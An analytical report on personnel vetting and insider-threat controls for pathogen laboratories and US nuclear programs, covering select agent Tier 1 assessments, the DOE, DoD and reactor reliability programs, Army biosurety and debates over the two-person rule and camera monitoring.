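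President Barack Obama took up the idea of a sorted list in 2010 with Executive Order 13546 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), which called for security that matched each agent's risk and disrupted legitimate work as little as possible. The Tier 1 category followed in October 2012. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2012) explains that experts judged each agent on its potential for mass casualties or devastating economic effects, and on how likely someone was to misuse it, including whether any state or group had shown an interest in it. The new requirement to assess people with access to Tier 1 agents took effect in April 2013.

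The 2012 rule was a compromise. It made assessment and monitoring compulsory, which went further than the two advisory bodies had wanted, but only for the most dangerous agents, and it left the methods to each institution. APHIS said it had "purposefully left the regulations in their general state" so that very different laboratories could each find a cost-effective way to comply. It drew on later NSABB guidance in its advice to those laboratories.

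### The Tier 1 suitability assessment

About half of registered institutions, 119 of 230 at the end of 2024, hold Tier 1 agents. Section 11(f) of the regulations, which appears in the eCFR's *§ 121.11 Security*, sets out their duties and requires their security plans to include procedures for assessing people. It does not specify any information that institutions must collect or what counts as passing.

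The detail is in the guidance, which the Federal Select Agent Program first issued in October 2012 and describes as recommendations.

| Stage | What the regulations require | What the guidance only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | A written procedure for assessing each person | Checks of work, education, licences and criminal record; references; an interview |
| The decision | Federal approval and an institutional assessment | A certifying official outside the person's chain of command, and a separate reviewer |
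| Reporting | Procedures for self-reporting and peer reporting, and training in them | Protection from retribution, and a plan for false reports |
| Continuing review | Ongoing monitoring by a method the institution chooses | Annual evaluations; repeat checks of criminal records and visa status |
| Opting out | Nothing | A voluntary break from Tier 1 access |
| Removal | Immediate notice to the program, with the reason, when access ends | Temporary suspension while the institution looks into a concern |
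| Appeal | Nothing | An internal appeal to people who can review the decision independently |

The Federal Select Agent Program advises institutions to judge the "whole person" by weighing good and bad information together with the circumstances. An old misdemeanour may matter less than how the applicant describes it, because under the guidance openness counts in a person's favour and an attempted cover-up counts against them. The program also suggests that several arrests, even without a conviction, may point to instability. That seems unfair to people from places where the police readily arrest people.

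Referees get the most searching questions. The guidance suggests asking them about the applicant's honesty, judgement and emotional stability, any odd dealings with colleagues, conflicting loyalties, and anything that might leave the person open to coercion. For someone who will supervise others, the institution may also look at past grievances and turnover among their staff. Drug tests, credit checks and medical evaluations are optional, and an institution that already uses them for hiring may use them here too.

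The regulations don't specify who should make the decision. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes a certifying official, who confirms that each person meets the institution's criteria, and a reviewer, perhaps a lawyer or a security officer, who offers the responsible official a second opinion. If resources are short, the responsible official may also act as the reviewer, which may leave no independent second opinion. Federal inspectors read the security plan and records and interview staff. At a minimum, they look for a formal description of the scheme and evidence that everyone concerned has enrolled and had adequate training. Such an inspection can show that the scheme exists, but little about whether the institution has judged people well.

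To encourage people to report problems, the Federal Select Agent Program asks an institution's leaders to keep personal information confidential and to support efforts to protect anyone who makes a report. An institution can also set up an opt-out, which should make self-reporting easier. According to the program, a worker who is ill for a long time or on leave could use it to give up Tier 1 access for a set period, and the institution would not have to report this. A scientist in difficulty could then step back without starting a formal inquiry.

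Under the guidance, a person removed from Tier 1 access may sometimes keep access to other select agents, which include ricin and the SARS virus. This makes sense if their duties have changed, but much less if the institution has concluded that they cannot be trusted. The responsible official can, however, also consider repeated rule-breaking when deciding on access to the other agents.

Guidance is looser for short-term trainees, who usually stay less than 30 days. The host laboratory may accept checks by the trainee's home institution instead of repeating them. It can also have an instructor watch the work and keep the trainee away from the freezers.

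### One applicant, two checks

Suppose Anna, a German microbiologist on a valid US work visa, is about to join a university laboratory that studies the plague bacterium, a Tier 1 agent. Six years ago, as a student in another state, she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour after a fight. Her last supervisor suspected her of spoiling a rival's cultures but could not prove it. She voluntarily sees a therapist for depression, has large debts, and lists a safety certificate on her CV that she never completed.

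The FBI would find no grounds for refusing her. Her visa is valid, Germany isn't on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, and neither an offence that carries a year or less in prison nor choosing to see a therapist is a bar. The databases that Walker and Cassidy mention probably wouldn't contain her supervisor's suspicion, her debts or the false line on her CV. If she had a conviction in Germany, the FBI might miss that too, since Berger and colleagues report that background information on foreign nationals is often missing or hard to get.

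The university could find out more, depending on how many of the optional steps it takes. It could use Anna's past addresses to find the misdemeanour in the right court records, though this would do her little harm if she had already mentioned it. A call to the body that issues the certificate would expose the false claim. That lie is probably the most useful thing a pre-access check could find, because it concerns safety. The suspected sabotage is harder to uncover because Anna chooses her own referees, and a former supervisor with no proof may decide it is safer to say nothing. Her debts would come up only if the university ran credit checks, and her depression only if she mentioned it or an occupational health doctor asked.

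Suppose that a year and a half later she loses credit for a major result, stops speaking to her colleagues and starts working alone at night. None of this would appear in the FBI's databases. The university must have a peer-reporting procedure by then, so someone in the laboratory could report her, but only if they saw her behaviour as a safety concern rather than just a bad month.

An applicant with a clean record, good references and a hidden purpose would probably pass both the background check and the suitability assessment. The FBI's search of national security records might catch such a person, but only if an agency already suspects them.

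### What vetting costs research

Berger and colleagues collected accounts of the rules' burdens from universities, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories. Background checks and suitability assessments for Tier 1 staff could cost more than $2,000 a person. Some universities also paid for an annual review by a psychiatrist, which the regulations do not require. These sums are modest beside a scientist's salary, and delays seem to have been a bigger problem. Clearance could take from one to a few months for a US citizen and much longer for a foreign national. Until they are cleared, new recruits need a constant escort near select agents and can contribute little, while their salaries use up grant money.

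Many laboratories responded by limiting the number of staff with access, and several research institutions cut back or ended their visiting scientist programs. Some stopped hiring foreign scientists because they could not afford to pay salaries during the wait for approval. Public health and veterinary laboratories had a particular problem because their staff share open rooms, so nearly all of them would have needed vetting. Several gave up their Tier 1 status or their registration, and the personnel rules were a major reason.

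Fewer people with access also means fewer potential insider threats, so part of what researchers consider a drawback improves security. But doctors send samples to public health laboratories during an outbreak, and losing those laboratories' expertise could leave the country less prepared for an attack.

Responsible officials at several universities said that their scientists also resented the assessments as intrusive, and that a general feeling of "big brother" contributed to some people leaving the field. None of the officials had seen a researcher drop out specifically to avoid the assessment.

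Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and warn that their findings are illustrative, not averages. The national totals are suggestive but hard to interpret. The National Research Council counted 388 registered institutions and 13,609 approved people in September 2009. By the end of 2024 there were 230 institutions and 8,902 people, falls of 41 and 35 per cent. Vetting can't explain the whole decline, because the 2012 rule also removed many agents from the list, so some laboratories no longer needed to register, and others left because of the cost of alarms and barriers.

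### Privacy, disability and nationality

Institutions that follow the guidance will collect a lot of sensitive information about their staff. The Federal Select Agent Program says that the suitability rules do not override federal, state or local laws on employment and privacy. According to the program's FAQ, federal health-privacy law generally requires a doctor to get the patient's written authorisation before telling an employer the results of a medical examination. But a person who wants the job may feel unable to refuse, which weakens this safeguard.

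The harshest rule on disability is in the FBI's check. The statute as written imposes a lifetime bar on someone whom a court committed to a psychiatric hospital at 19, even if they have been well for decades. Federal gun law has a bar in almost the same words, and its regulations exempt people who entered hospital voluntarily. At the institutional stage, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally allows an employer to ask current staff about their health only when the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Questions to staff who work with plague would often meet that test. The guidance still provides for referees to comment on an applicant's "emotional or mental stability", although a former colleague's impression of that is poor evidence.

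The nationality bar applies regardless of what a person has done. A student who opposes and has fled a government on the terrorism list is still ineligible until she becomes a permanent resident. Scientists from other foreign countries can apply, but CDC says they must already be in the United States on a valid visa, so an employer has to bring them into the country before knowing whether they will pass.

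The Federal Select Agent Program acknowledges that losing Tier 1 access can severely damage a career, and it recommends that leaders consult their lawyers and treat everyone consistently. But the regulations give no right to appeal an institution's own judgement. A scientist whom the FBI rejects can challenge the facts, whereas one whom a university finds unsuitable may have to rely on the university's goodwill or on employment law.

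Canada leaves more of the judgement to the government. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, people who work with the most dangerous agents need a security clearance from the Public Health Agency of Canada, valid for up to five years. Officials weigh the results of criminal record and intelligence service checks instead of relying only on a list of automatic disqualifications. Anyone refused a clearance can ask for reconsideration and present their case. This gives applicants a better hearing than the FBI's check does, but a government office is further from the laboratory and less likely to notice when someone there begins to change.

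## Nuclear and military personnel reliability programs

US nuclear programs combine two kinds of checks that the select agent rules keep separate. Investigators look into a person's past, while supervisors and doctors monitor how the person is doing now. One named official weighs all of this, decides whether to certify the person, and can withdraw the certification at short notice.

Three programs work roughly this way. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers people who handle nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program (HRP) covers people who build, guard or transport weapons and the material inside them. Each company that operates a civilian power reactor runs its own program under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules.

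These programs go further than a security clearance, which mainly concerns whether the government can trust someone with secrets. A technician who would never reveal a secret could still be dangerous next to a warhead if he were drunk, seriously ill or furious with his supervisor.

### How a person gets certified

The Energy Department's program has the most detailed public rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, in its July 2026 version, first defines which jobs it covers. A job falls under the program if it gives access to the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, involves work on nuclear explosives, or reveals weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments. A site can nominate other jobs whose holders could do serious damage, but a manager must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary, and the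 site must adopt those controls if practicable. This order is sensible because removing access that someone doesn't need takes less work than examining them every year, and it also protects against people whom the examiners would misjudge.

A candidate needs a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of top secret, and must sign releases that let the program collect and share information about them. Their supervisor then reports any concerns from personal knowledge. Possible concerns include arrests, threats, drug use, recurring money trouble, absenteeism and "the appearance of being under unusual stress", a criterion broad enough that it would apply to most people at some point.

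A physician chosen by the site assesses the candidate's health, and a clinical psychologist gives the candidate a written test and an interview. Both need an analysis of the job's tasks before they can start. The psychologist may give the results only to the physician and the site's medical director, who sends management a recommendation. A management official considers the recommendation, the supervisor's report, and the drug and alcohol tests, while a security specialist reviews the candidate's personnel security file. Some candidates also undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph, which the National Research Council thought too error-prone for pathogen laboratories.

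The certifying official, who is the site's senior federal manager or that manager's delegate, makes the final decision. Under the rules, this official must resolve any doubt against the candidate. The official can refuse a candidate over a concern that the clearance office has already settled in the candidate's favour.

The supervisor, medical staff, management official and security specialist repeat their reviews of everyone in the program each year. The psychologist repeats the interview annually and the written test every third year. The site tests workers for drugs and alcohol at random at least once every 12 months, and anyone who fails to appear within two hours of notice is treated as refusing the test. A worker whose breath test shows the equivalent of 0.02 per cent alcohol, a quarter of the usual American driving limit, is sent home for 24 hours. If a supervisor suspects that someone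 is drunk or on drugs, a second manager or a member of the medical staff must agree before the site can order a test, which gives workers some protection from a hostile boss.

The Defense Department gives more of the work to the military chain of command. Its manual for the program, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), was last amended in May 2022. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a certifying official reads the nominee's security clearance investigation, reviews their personnel and health records, and interviews them in person. The official and others must then keep them under "frequent and consistent" observation. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in designated command-and-control posts also face random polygraphs. Military doctors advise the certifying official on health. Energy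 Department candidates routinely take a psychological test, but Defense Department nominees whose records raise no concerns do not.

Civilian reactor companies themselves decide who gets unescorted access, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* and *Fitness for Duty Programs*. They verify the applicant's identity and employment, check credit and references, and obtain a criminal record check from the FBI. Applicants take a written psychological test, followed by a clinical interview if the result raises a concern or the job is especially critical. A reviewing official at the company then grants or refuses access. Supervisors review each worker annually, and if a supervisor has not seen enough of someone to form an opinion, the company must interview that person.

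Reactor workers are less certain to be drug tested in a given year than workers in the HRP. Each year, a company must run at least half as many random tests as it has covered workers. If it runs only that minimum and every draw is independent, about six in ten workers will go the whole year without a test. The penalties are fixed, however. A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first positive result and for five years after a second, and is permanently barred for trying to cheat the test.

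| | Defense Department (PRP) | Energy Department (HRP) | Civilian reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Those who work with nuclear weapons or their command and control | Those with access to nuclear explosives or the most sensitive material, and some others | Those with unescorted access to a plant's protected areas |
| Who certifies | Certifying official in the chain of command | Senior federal manager at the site, or a delegate | Reviewing official at the operating company |
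| Investigation | Clearance investigation and personnel records | Q clearance and an annual review of the security file | Identity, jobs, credit, references and criminal record |
| Health | Review of health records, with more if needed | Annual medical assessment and psychologist's interview; written test at entry and every third year | Written psychological test; interview in some cases |
| Drugs and alcohol | Drug testing | Both at entry, and at random at least once a year | Both at entry and at random |
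| Observation | By the certifying official and others | By supervisors and colleagues, with a duty to report | By supervisors and colleagues, with a duty to report |
| Challenge to removal | Review by a more senior official | Reconsideration or a hearing, with further review by an Under Secretary | Independent review inside the company |

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed loosening the reactor rules. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would lower the rate of random testing for most employees, except those who perform critical safety or security functions, and end companies' annual audits of the laboratories that analyse the samples. The Commission estimates that the whole package, which covers much more than personnel, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The public had until 27 July to comment. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections,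 baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the Commission will also retire its separate inspection procedures for access authorisation and fitness for duty, and move their most important parts into two broader ones. Routine security inspection would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. This may be a reasonable saving, but inspectors will have less time to check whether supervisors actually observe their staff.

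### Removal and appeal

If a supervisor in the Energy Department's program reasonably believes that a technician is no longer reliable, for example after he threatens a colleague, the supervisor must immediately take him off his duties and bar him from the areas holding nuclear material, even with an escort. The supervisor must tell the management official within 24 hours. The official then directs a temporary removal and must write to the technician within five business days.

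Temporary removal is a precaution. The Code of Federal Regulations specifies that it is not a finding of unfitness and is not in itself a reason to cut anyone's pay or benefits, which should make supervisors more willing to use it.

The management official then looks into what happened. If the technician still meets the standard, he goes back to work. If not, the management official sends a written case history to the certifying official. The certifying official can reinstate the technician, keep him out while he completes treatment or some other step, or recommend that the site's senior manager revoke his certification. Only the senior manager can revoke it, and a government lawyer must check the supporting report before the technician receives his letter.

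The technician has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At a hearing he can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. He must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify taking him back, and the judge must resolve any doubt against him. The judge also cannot consider evidence that he has reformed since the manager's decision, so a technician who needs treatment is better off completing it before the manager rules. Either side can then ask an Under Secretary for a final decision based on the written record.

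That standard is hard to meet, but he learns the reasons, and someone outside his workplace hears his case. The select agent regulations give less protection to a scientist whose university finds her unsuitable.

Reactor workers get an independent review by their own company's management. In the military program, an official senior to the certifying official reviews a decision to decertify. Neither process includes an outside judge like the one the Energy Department provides.

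### How many people the military removed

The best-known figures for the military program come from the Cold War. According to Defense Department data, about 119,000 people were in the PRP in 1977, and the services decertified nearly 5,000 of them that year, or roughly 4 per cent. Drug abuse accounted for more than a quarter of these cases, and physical or mental conditions and character traits together accounted for about another quarter. The rest involved negligence, contempt for rules, convictions or alcohol.

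If everyone had faced the same 4 per cent risk each year, about a third of a group certified together would have lost their certification within ten years. Very few of the people removed can have been planning sabotage. The program mostly removed people who were ill, careless or using drugs, so the number of removals is not a measure of how many attacks it prevented. The figures are also nearly 50 years old. The 4 per cent rate is no guide to the rate today, because the United States has since cut its nuclear forces drastically, and both the rules and the pattern of drug use have changed.

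### Cheating and drugs among certified crews

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test. Criminal investigators had found the answers on officers' phones while investigating illegal drugs at several bases. At the height of the inquiry, the Air Force had taken 92 officers, all certified as reliable, off launch duty. They made up nearly half of the base's crews.

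In 2014, the Air Force found that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base had cheated on a proficiency test. Most of them could probably have passed honestly. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders treated a perfect score as the way to promotion, and officers came to see anything less as failure. The Air Force removed nine commanders, the colonel in charge of the base's missile wing resigned, and the test became pass or fail so that nobody could rank officers by their marks. Later that year, two reviews for Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel criticised the burden of inspections and administration across the nuclear forces, including in the reliability program. The Department of the Air Force's current manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, was substantially revised to let certifying officials reach decisions more efficiently.

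As far as anyone has shown, the cheating did not put a missile at risk, but it undermines the assumption that colleagues will report one another. Ivins's friends kept quiet about one man they liked. At Malmstrom, dozens of officers were breaking the same rule, so a report would have exposed the reporter's friends and possibly the reporter. Observation by colleagues works best against someone who stands out from the group and much less well against misconduct that the group regards as normal.

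Drug testing also misses some drug use. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had been buying, selling and taking LSD. The Air Force disciplined 14 of them, though no one accused the airmen of using drugs on duty. The military had dropped LSD from its standard drug tests in 2006 because few people tested positive, so a random test would not have detected it.

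### Why people hide treatment

A certified person who begins to feel depressed has a reason not to see a doctor. Under the Energy Department's rules, they must immediately tell the program's medical staff about any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment. The medical staff may then recommend removing the person from their duties, and colleagues would notice the absence. Someone who says nothing and recovers may avoid both consequences.

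The duty to report can therefore make a workforce less safe, depending on how many people it deters from seeking treatment. Suppose that 50 certified people at a site need treatment, and that 30 would seek it if it were private. If the duty to report deters half of those 30, the site learns about 15 people and can manage the risk they pose, but 35 people go untreated instead of 20. Whether this makes the site safer overall depends on how dangerous the untreated people are and how much the site can do for those it knows about, and nobody seems to have measured either.

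In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden a recurrence of mental illness from his employer, deliberately flew his airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The French accident investigators concluded that he probably stayed silent partly because he feared losing his right to fly and had no insurance to cover the lost income. They recommended that airlines and regulators reduce these consequences for pilots.

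The Energy Department's program has several features that should help. Temporary removal does not by itself stop someone's pay. Workers can refer themselves for an evaluation, and the medical standards aim partly at early treatment and rehabilitation. Someone who completes an approved drug or alcohol program can return to duty, subject to unannounced tests and counselling for three years. Because the psychologist reports only to other medical staff, a supervisor may never see what a worker said in an interview.

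For civilian laboratories, Sandia National Laboratories' *Personnel Reliability Program Plan Template* recommends a voluntary opt-out like the one in the select agent guidance, with no stigma or punishment for using it. It also suggests anonymous, no-fault ways to report concerns. But it lists reduced pay among the possible consequences when an employer finds someone unreliable, so staff would need to be confident that asking for a break will not lead to that finding.

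These protections safeguard pay better than career prospects. A missile officer who spends six months away from duty may keep full pay and still fall behind for promotion. Staff will judge the policy by what happened to the last person who asked for help, and one bad case could outweigh many written assurances.

### Biosurety, the Army's version for pathogens

The U.S. Army has already applied this model to biological laboratories, under the name biological surety or biosurety, and says it based the program on its existing surety program for chemical agents. According to Samuel (2011), the Army's reliability program is meant to ensure that everyone who works with nuclear material, chemical agents or biological agents meets the highest standards of reliability. As in the original model, certifying officials judge individuals, a commander or laboratory director acts as reviewing official, and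 other staff handle security files, drug tests and day-to-day monitoring.

Scientists had to pass the FBI's security risk assessment and a separate Army investigation, and then underwent medical monitoring, random drug tests and continuing evaluation. They also trained in the laboratory under a mentor, which gave an experienced colleague a reason to watch a newcomer work. Mentoring seems well suited to research, where a supervisor may otherwise see little more than the results.

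Some of the Army's criteria were poorly suited to screening scientists. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the Army's July 2008 regulation, now inactive, as listing "arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness, hostility" and extreme moods among the traits that could disqualify someone. Read strictly, the criteria of arrogance and inflexibility could have excluded many successful scientists, but they would have done little to flag Ivins, who was well liked.

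The Defense Department later adapted biosurety to the Tier 1 system. An earlier departmental instruction required anyone who needed access to Tier 1 agents to go through the FBI's check and then the biological reliability program. It also directed laboratories to keep the number of people with access to a minimum. Its replacement (Department of Defense, 2020) still provides for a personnel reliability program. A military scientist works under a formal certification scheme, while a civilian scientist working with the same bacterium undergoes a suitability assessment that the university largely designs.

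The Army's biosurety program shows that an organisation can apply the roles, forms and tests of weapons reliability programs to work with microbes. It is weaker evidence that this approach would work elsewhere, because the Army applied it in its own laboratories, where it already employed the staff, controlled the buildings and had a medical service.

### What the model depends on

Removing someone from the HRP is effective across Energy Department sites because they share a single employer. When a certified worker moves between sites, the new site verifies the certification, adds the worker to its own testing program and keeps the original date for the next annual review, so someone in trouble at one site can't simply start again at the next. Reactor companies are separate businesses that often use the same travelling contractors, so the access rules require them to share information about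 whom they have refused. Without such an arrangement, a removal protects only the organisation that ordered it, as can happen with select agent suspensions.

The workforce also has to be small, because most of the work takes an expert's time. At four interviews a day, a psychologist would need about 250 working days to see 1,000 people once. An organisation could do this for its most sensitive posts, but not for every customer of a popular service. Sandia's template could help a laboratory decide which posts to cover. Its list of posts that need reliability measures includes an IT manager who can reach the records and the server room but not the pathogens.

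The programs assume that people come to a fixed place. A worker can hardly take a breath test within two hours if the nearest certified technician is in another city. Under the HRP, anyone on sick leave for five or more consecutive days must see the medical staff in person before returning to normal duties. A fixed site also makes removal simple, since a guard can turn someone away at the gate. Regulators are beginning to relax this assumption about location for reactors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists remote fitness assessments among the changes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposals, which also include a new framework for very small reactors. A remote interview may be adequate for a scheduled evaluation, but it can't replace everyday observation.

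Legal authority over medical information is probably the hardest condition for a private company to meet. An Energy Department worker has to sign medical releases and give "full, frank, and truthful answers" to relevant questions, and can lose certification for refusing. At reactors licensed under the newest rules, the Code of Federal Regulations allows someone to withdraw consent to a background investigation at any time, but withdrawal is sufficient grounds for denying access. Nuclear employers can insist on consent because federal regulations require it. A company acting on its own initiative would have to justify each medical question under ordinary employment and disability law.

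The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) gave the HRP regulations a conditional expiry date five years after the change took effect. The Secretary of Energy can extend that date repeatedly, by up to five years each time. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless the Department withdrew it in response to objections. Many of the Department's other regulations got only one year, but it chose five for the group that includes the HRP rules because they help protect its staff, facilities, materials and information.

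## The two-person rule in nuclear work and in laboratories

Even a careful reliability program will sometimes certify the wrong person. The two-person rule limits the damage because even certified people are never alone with the dangerous item. US nuclear programs apply the rule strictly. Pathogen laboratories have mostly used looser versions, and in 2008 the directors of the highest-containment laboratories argued that the strict version would make their work less safe.

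### What the nuclear rule requires

US nuclear programs call the rule the two-person concept. The newest official text is the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), an order approved on 5 August 2026 for people who assemble, dismantle and move nuclear explosives. Its aim is that no lone individual should have unrestricted access to one. Unless two locks or another approved security system protect the explosive, a two-person team must be in the area. Each member of the team must:

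- hold certification under the Human Reliability Program
- have permission to be in the area
- understand the technical task under way
- know the safety and security rules that apply to it
- be placed where they could notice a mistake or a forbidden act and respond to it.

The military has a similar rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in 2021, requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, both of whom must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. It also requires units to use as few people as the work allows.

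The last three items on the Energy Department's list matter as much as the second person's presence. A guard who doesn't know the procedure can watch a technician attach a cable and later confirm who was in the room, but can't tell whether it was the wrong cable or the right one at the wrong moment.

In the Air Force, a no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has several provisions to keep the two-person requirement from becoming a formality. Two people cannot form a team if both have only interim certification. Guards who control entry to the zone cannot count as the partner of someone inside it. A visitor who doesn't qualify for a team may enter only for a specific task, escorted by a full two-person team whose members can recognise a wrong act. A team member who sees a wrong act must step in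 immediately and then report it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars from two-person teams anyone cleared to know how a weapon might be vulnerable to a deliberate unauthorised detonation, probably because such a person could do something their partner would not recognise as dangerous.

The Department of Energy applies the rule at two levels. Zone coverage requires a team that meets the conditions above to be in the area. Person-to-person coverage is stricter and applies when one person could do great harm quickly, for example when a weapon's conventional explosive is exposed. In that case, nobody may be alone within about six feet of the explosive. Both team members must watch every operation, and both are responsible for its safety. Someone reads each step of the procedure aloud, and the team carries it out and records it as done only afterward.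 If the two workers can't both step back from the explosive while one of them reads, a third person must read.

The rule also covers test equipment that plugs into a nuclear explosive, presumably because someone could tamper with a tester that another crew later connects. The Department of the Air Force can apply two-person control to certain weapon components from manufacture to destruction.

The Air Force requires people to report a violation whenever somebody alone in a no-lone zone had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if they didn't touch it. Partners may briefly lose sight of each other if neither could have done anything wrong in that time. In a larger team, one member may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon. People can be justified in departing from the rule during a real emergency, but not during an exercise.

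### Four uses of a second person

A second person can prevent, detect, or deter a solo act, or rescue someone after an accident. These functions have different requirements, and much of the disagreement about the two-person rule in laboratories comes from people having different functions in mind.

A two-person rule prevents an act most reliably when the act physically requires two people. The Air Force can secure a storage area with two padlocks that no one can open alone, and neither keyholder has to watch or understand the other. Detection requires a partner who knows enough and is attentive enough to see that something is wrong. Deterrence requires only that would-be thieves believe someone would notice, so even an inattentive partner may deter them. Rescue requires a partner close enough to help, but that partner doesn't have to suspect anyone.

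The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, and says the word does not imply absolute assurance.

In 2009 a National Research Council committee noticed that people arguing about a laboratory two-person rule often meant different arrangements, and it described five. How well each one performs the four functions is partly a matter of judgement.

| Arrangement | Prevents a solo act | Detects it | Deters it | Provides a rescuer |
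|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person works and another only watches | Often, if the watcher can follow the work | Best chance | Strongly | Yes |
| Two people do separate work in the same laboratory | Rarely | By luck | Somewhat | Yes |
| One person works and another assists | Often, during that task | Good chance | Strongly | Yes |
| One person is inside and another nearby outside, in regular contact | No | Only if cameras show it | Somewhat | Yes, after a delay |
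| Cameras record the room | No | Usually afterwards | Somewhat | Only if someone is watching live |

The first arrangement is closest to the nuclear rule, and it was the most expensive and the least popular with scientists. The second was the most common in 2009, and laboratories almost always adopted it for safety. The committee saw the third at a research centre at Harvard Medical School, where the extra help was welcome during complicated procedures. It may be the easiest to introduce because the second person has a job to do, although many experiments don't need an assistant.

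Unauthorized acts are harder for an observer to detect in biological research than in nuclear weapons work. Work on a nuclear explosive follows a written procedure, so the observer can compare each action with the step just read aloud. A research scientist, however, often decides what to do next based on the last result. The committee also pointed out that laboratory operations are visually subtle, and even a careful observer might miss the theft of a minute sample. A microbiologist watching a colleague move clear liquid between tubes may have no way of knowing what is in them.

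### Ebright and the laboratory directors

The dispute over the two-person rule in laboratories began after the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. In *How to fix biosecurity?*, Katsnelson interviewed Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University microbiologist who had long called for tighter security. Ebright said that if laboratories like Ivins's had had workspace video and a two-person rule in 2001, "in all likelihood the anthrax mailings would not have occurred".

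Ebright wanted Congress to require both measures. At that time, he wrote, the only specific physical security requirement for these laboratories was a lock on the door. Each institution otherwise wrote its own security plan and submitted it for federal approval. He thought this system wasn't working.

His claim is plausible if the FBI was right about Ivins, but "in all likelihood" is too confident, since neither measure would have covered spores grown elsewhere.

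The directors of all the major US maximum-containment laboratories met in 2008 to discuss a proposed two-person rule. These laboratories operate at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level, and handle viruses such as Ebola. *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues, 2009) reported the directors' consensus that video monitoring would be cheaper, more efficient and safer for staff than a two-person rule, and would give better assurance that people were handling pathogens properly.

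They objected mainly that an observer who is there only to satisfy the rule spends time in a dangerous room for no scientific purpose, and that the person working, aware that a colleague is standing idle, feels pressure to finish quickly. LeDuc and colleagues listed time pressure, stress, distraction and interruption as known precursors of human error. A hurried mistake with a lethal virus could kill the person who makes it. Joan Nichols, who was in charge of containment policies at the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas, had made the same point to Katsnelson, saying that working in pairs "causes more problems than it answers".

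The directors did accept a second person for some tasks:

- handling animals, especially monkeys and other primates
- maintenance on ladders, or other work with a risk of falling
- moving heavy or awkward objects
- training people who have not yet qualified to work alone.

All but the last are mainly about rescue or physical help. So the directors agreed that a second person is sometimes worth the additional exposure, but they wanted the decision to depend on how dangerous the task is.

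LeDuc and colleagues' objection about pressure is reasonable, but they did not compare accidents, errors or thefts in laboratories with and without the rule. They cited other authors who had reached similar conclusions, and a record of more than 30 years without a clinical infection in these laboratories. The record is good evidence of safe practice, but it cannot show how well the laboratories would resist an insider, who may cause no infection.

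The directors also had an interest in the result, because the rule would have bound them and they would have had to find the additional staff. They may still have been right, since they knew the work better than most of their critics, and an outsider could easily underestimate how tiring it is to spend hours in a pressurised suit. Practice was also less uniform than a consensus suggests. Two of the paper's authors were at Boston University, whose planned BSL-4 laboratory had announced that it would use both a two-person rule and video.

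The two sides were partly talking about different laboratories. Ebright considered BSL-4 laboratories an "almost infinitesimally small" part of the problem. He was more worried about some 400 BSL-3 laboratories, with about 15,000 staff, where most people with access to anthrax worked. Ivins's laboratory was also BSL-3. The argument against exposing an idle observer to incurable viruses is weaker at that level, since anthrax has a vaccine and can be treated with antibiotics.

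The directors' account of when the rule would be a burden also supports Ebright's case. LeDuc and colleagues wrote that several people are usually at work near one another on an ordinary day, so the rule would require additional staff mainly in the evenings, at weekends and on holidays. An insider would most want to be alone in the laboratory at those times, so the rule would require the most additional staff when it adds the most security. A laboratory could avoid much of this extra staffing by allowing less work at night.

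### Cameras as a substitute

By 2009 every US BSL-4 laboratory had remote-controlled cameras that could follow a person around the room, according to LeDuc and colleagues. Some ran continuously, and a motion detector or a freezer door triggered the others. Freezers with the most dangerous pathogens usually also recorded who had opened them. LeDuc and colleagues argued that the cameras and freezer records together could provide a complete and potentially permanent account of who had taken what.

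A camera has advantages over a colleague. It puts no additional person at risk. A colleague can get bored or be talked out of making a report. Investigators can also replay a recording years later, when they know what to look for.

Camera monitoring is weak at detecting an illicit act as it happens and at stopping it. The National Research Council noted that real-time monitoring is expensive and needs people trained to recognise when a scientist is doing something illicit. The directors described their camera operators as security and program staff who knew the security and emergency plans well. That training is adequate for spotting a collapsed worker or a stranger at the freezer, but it may not be enough for noticing that an approved scientist is growing the wrong culture. Even if an operator did notice, someone would still have to get into the laboratory, which takes time at BSL-4.

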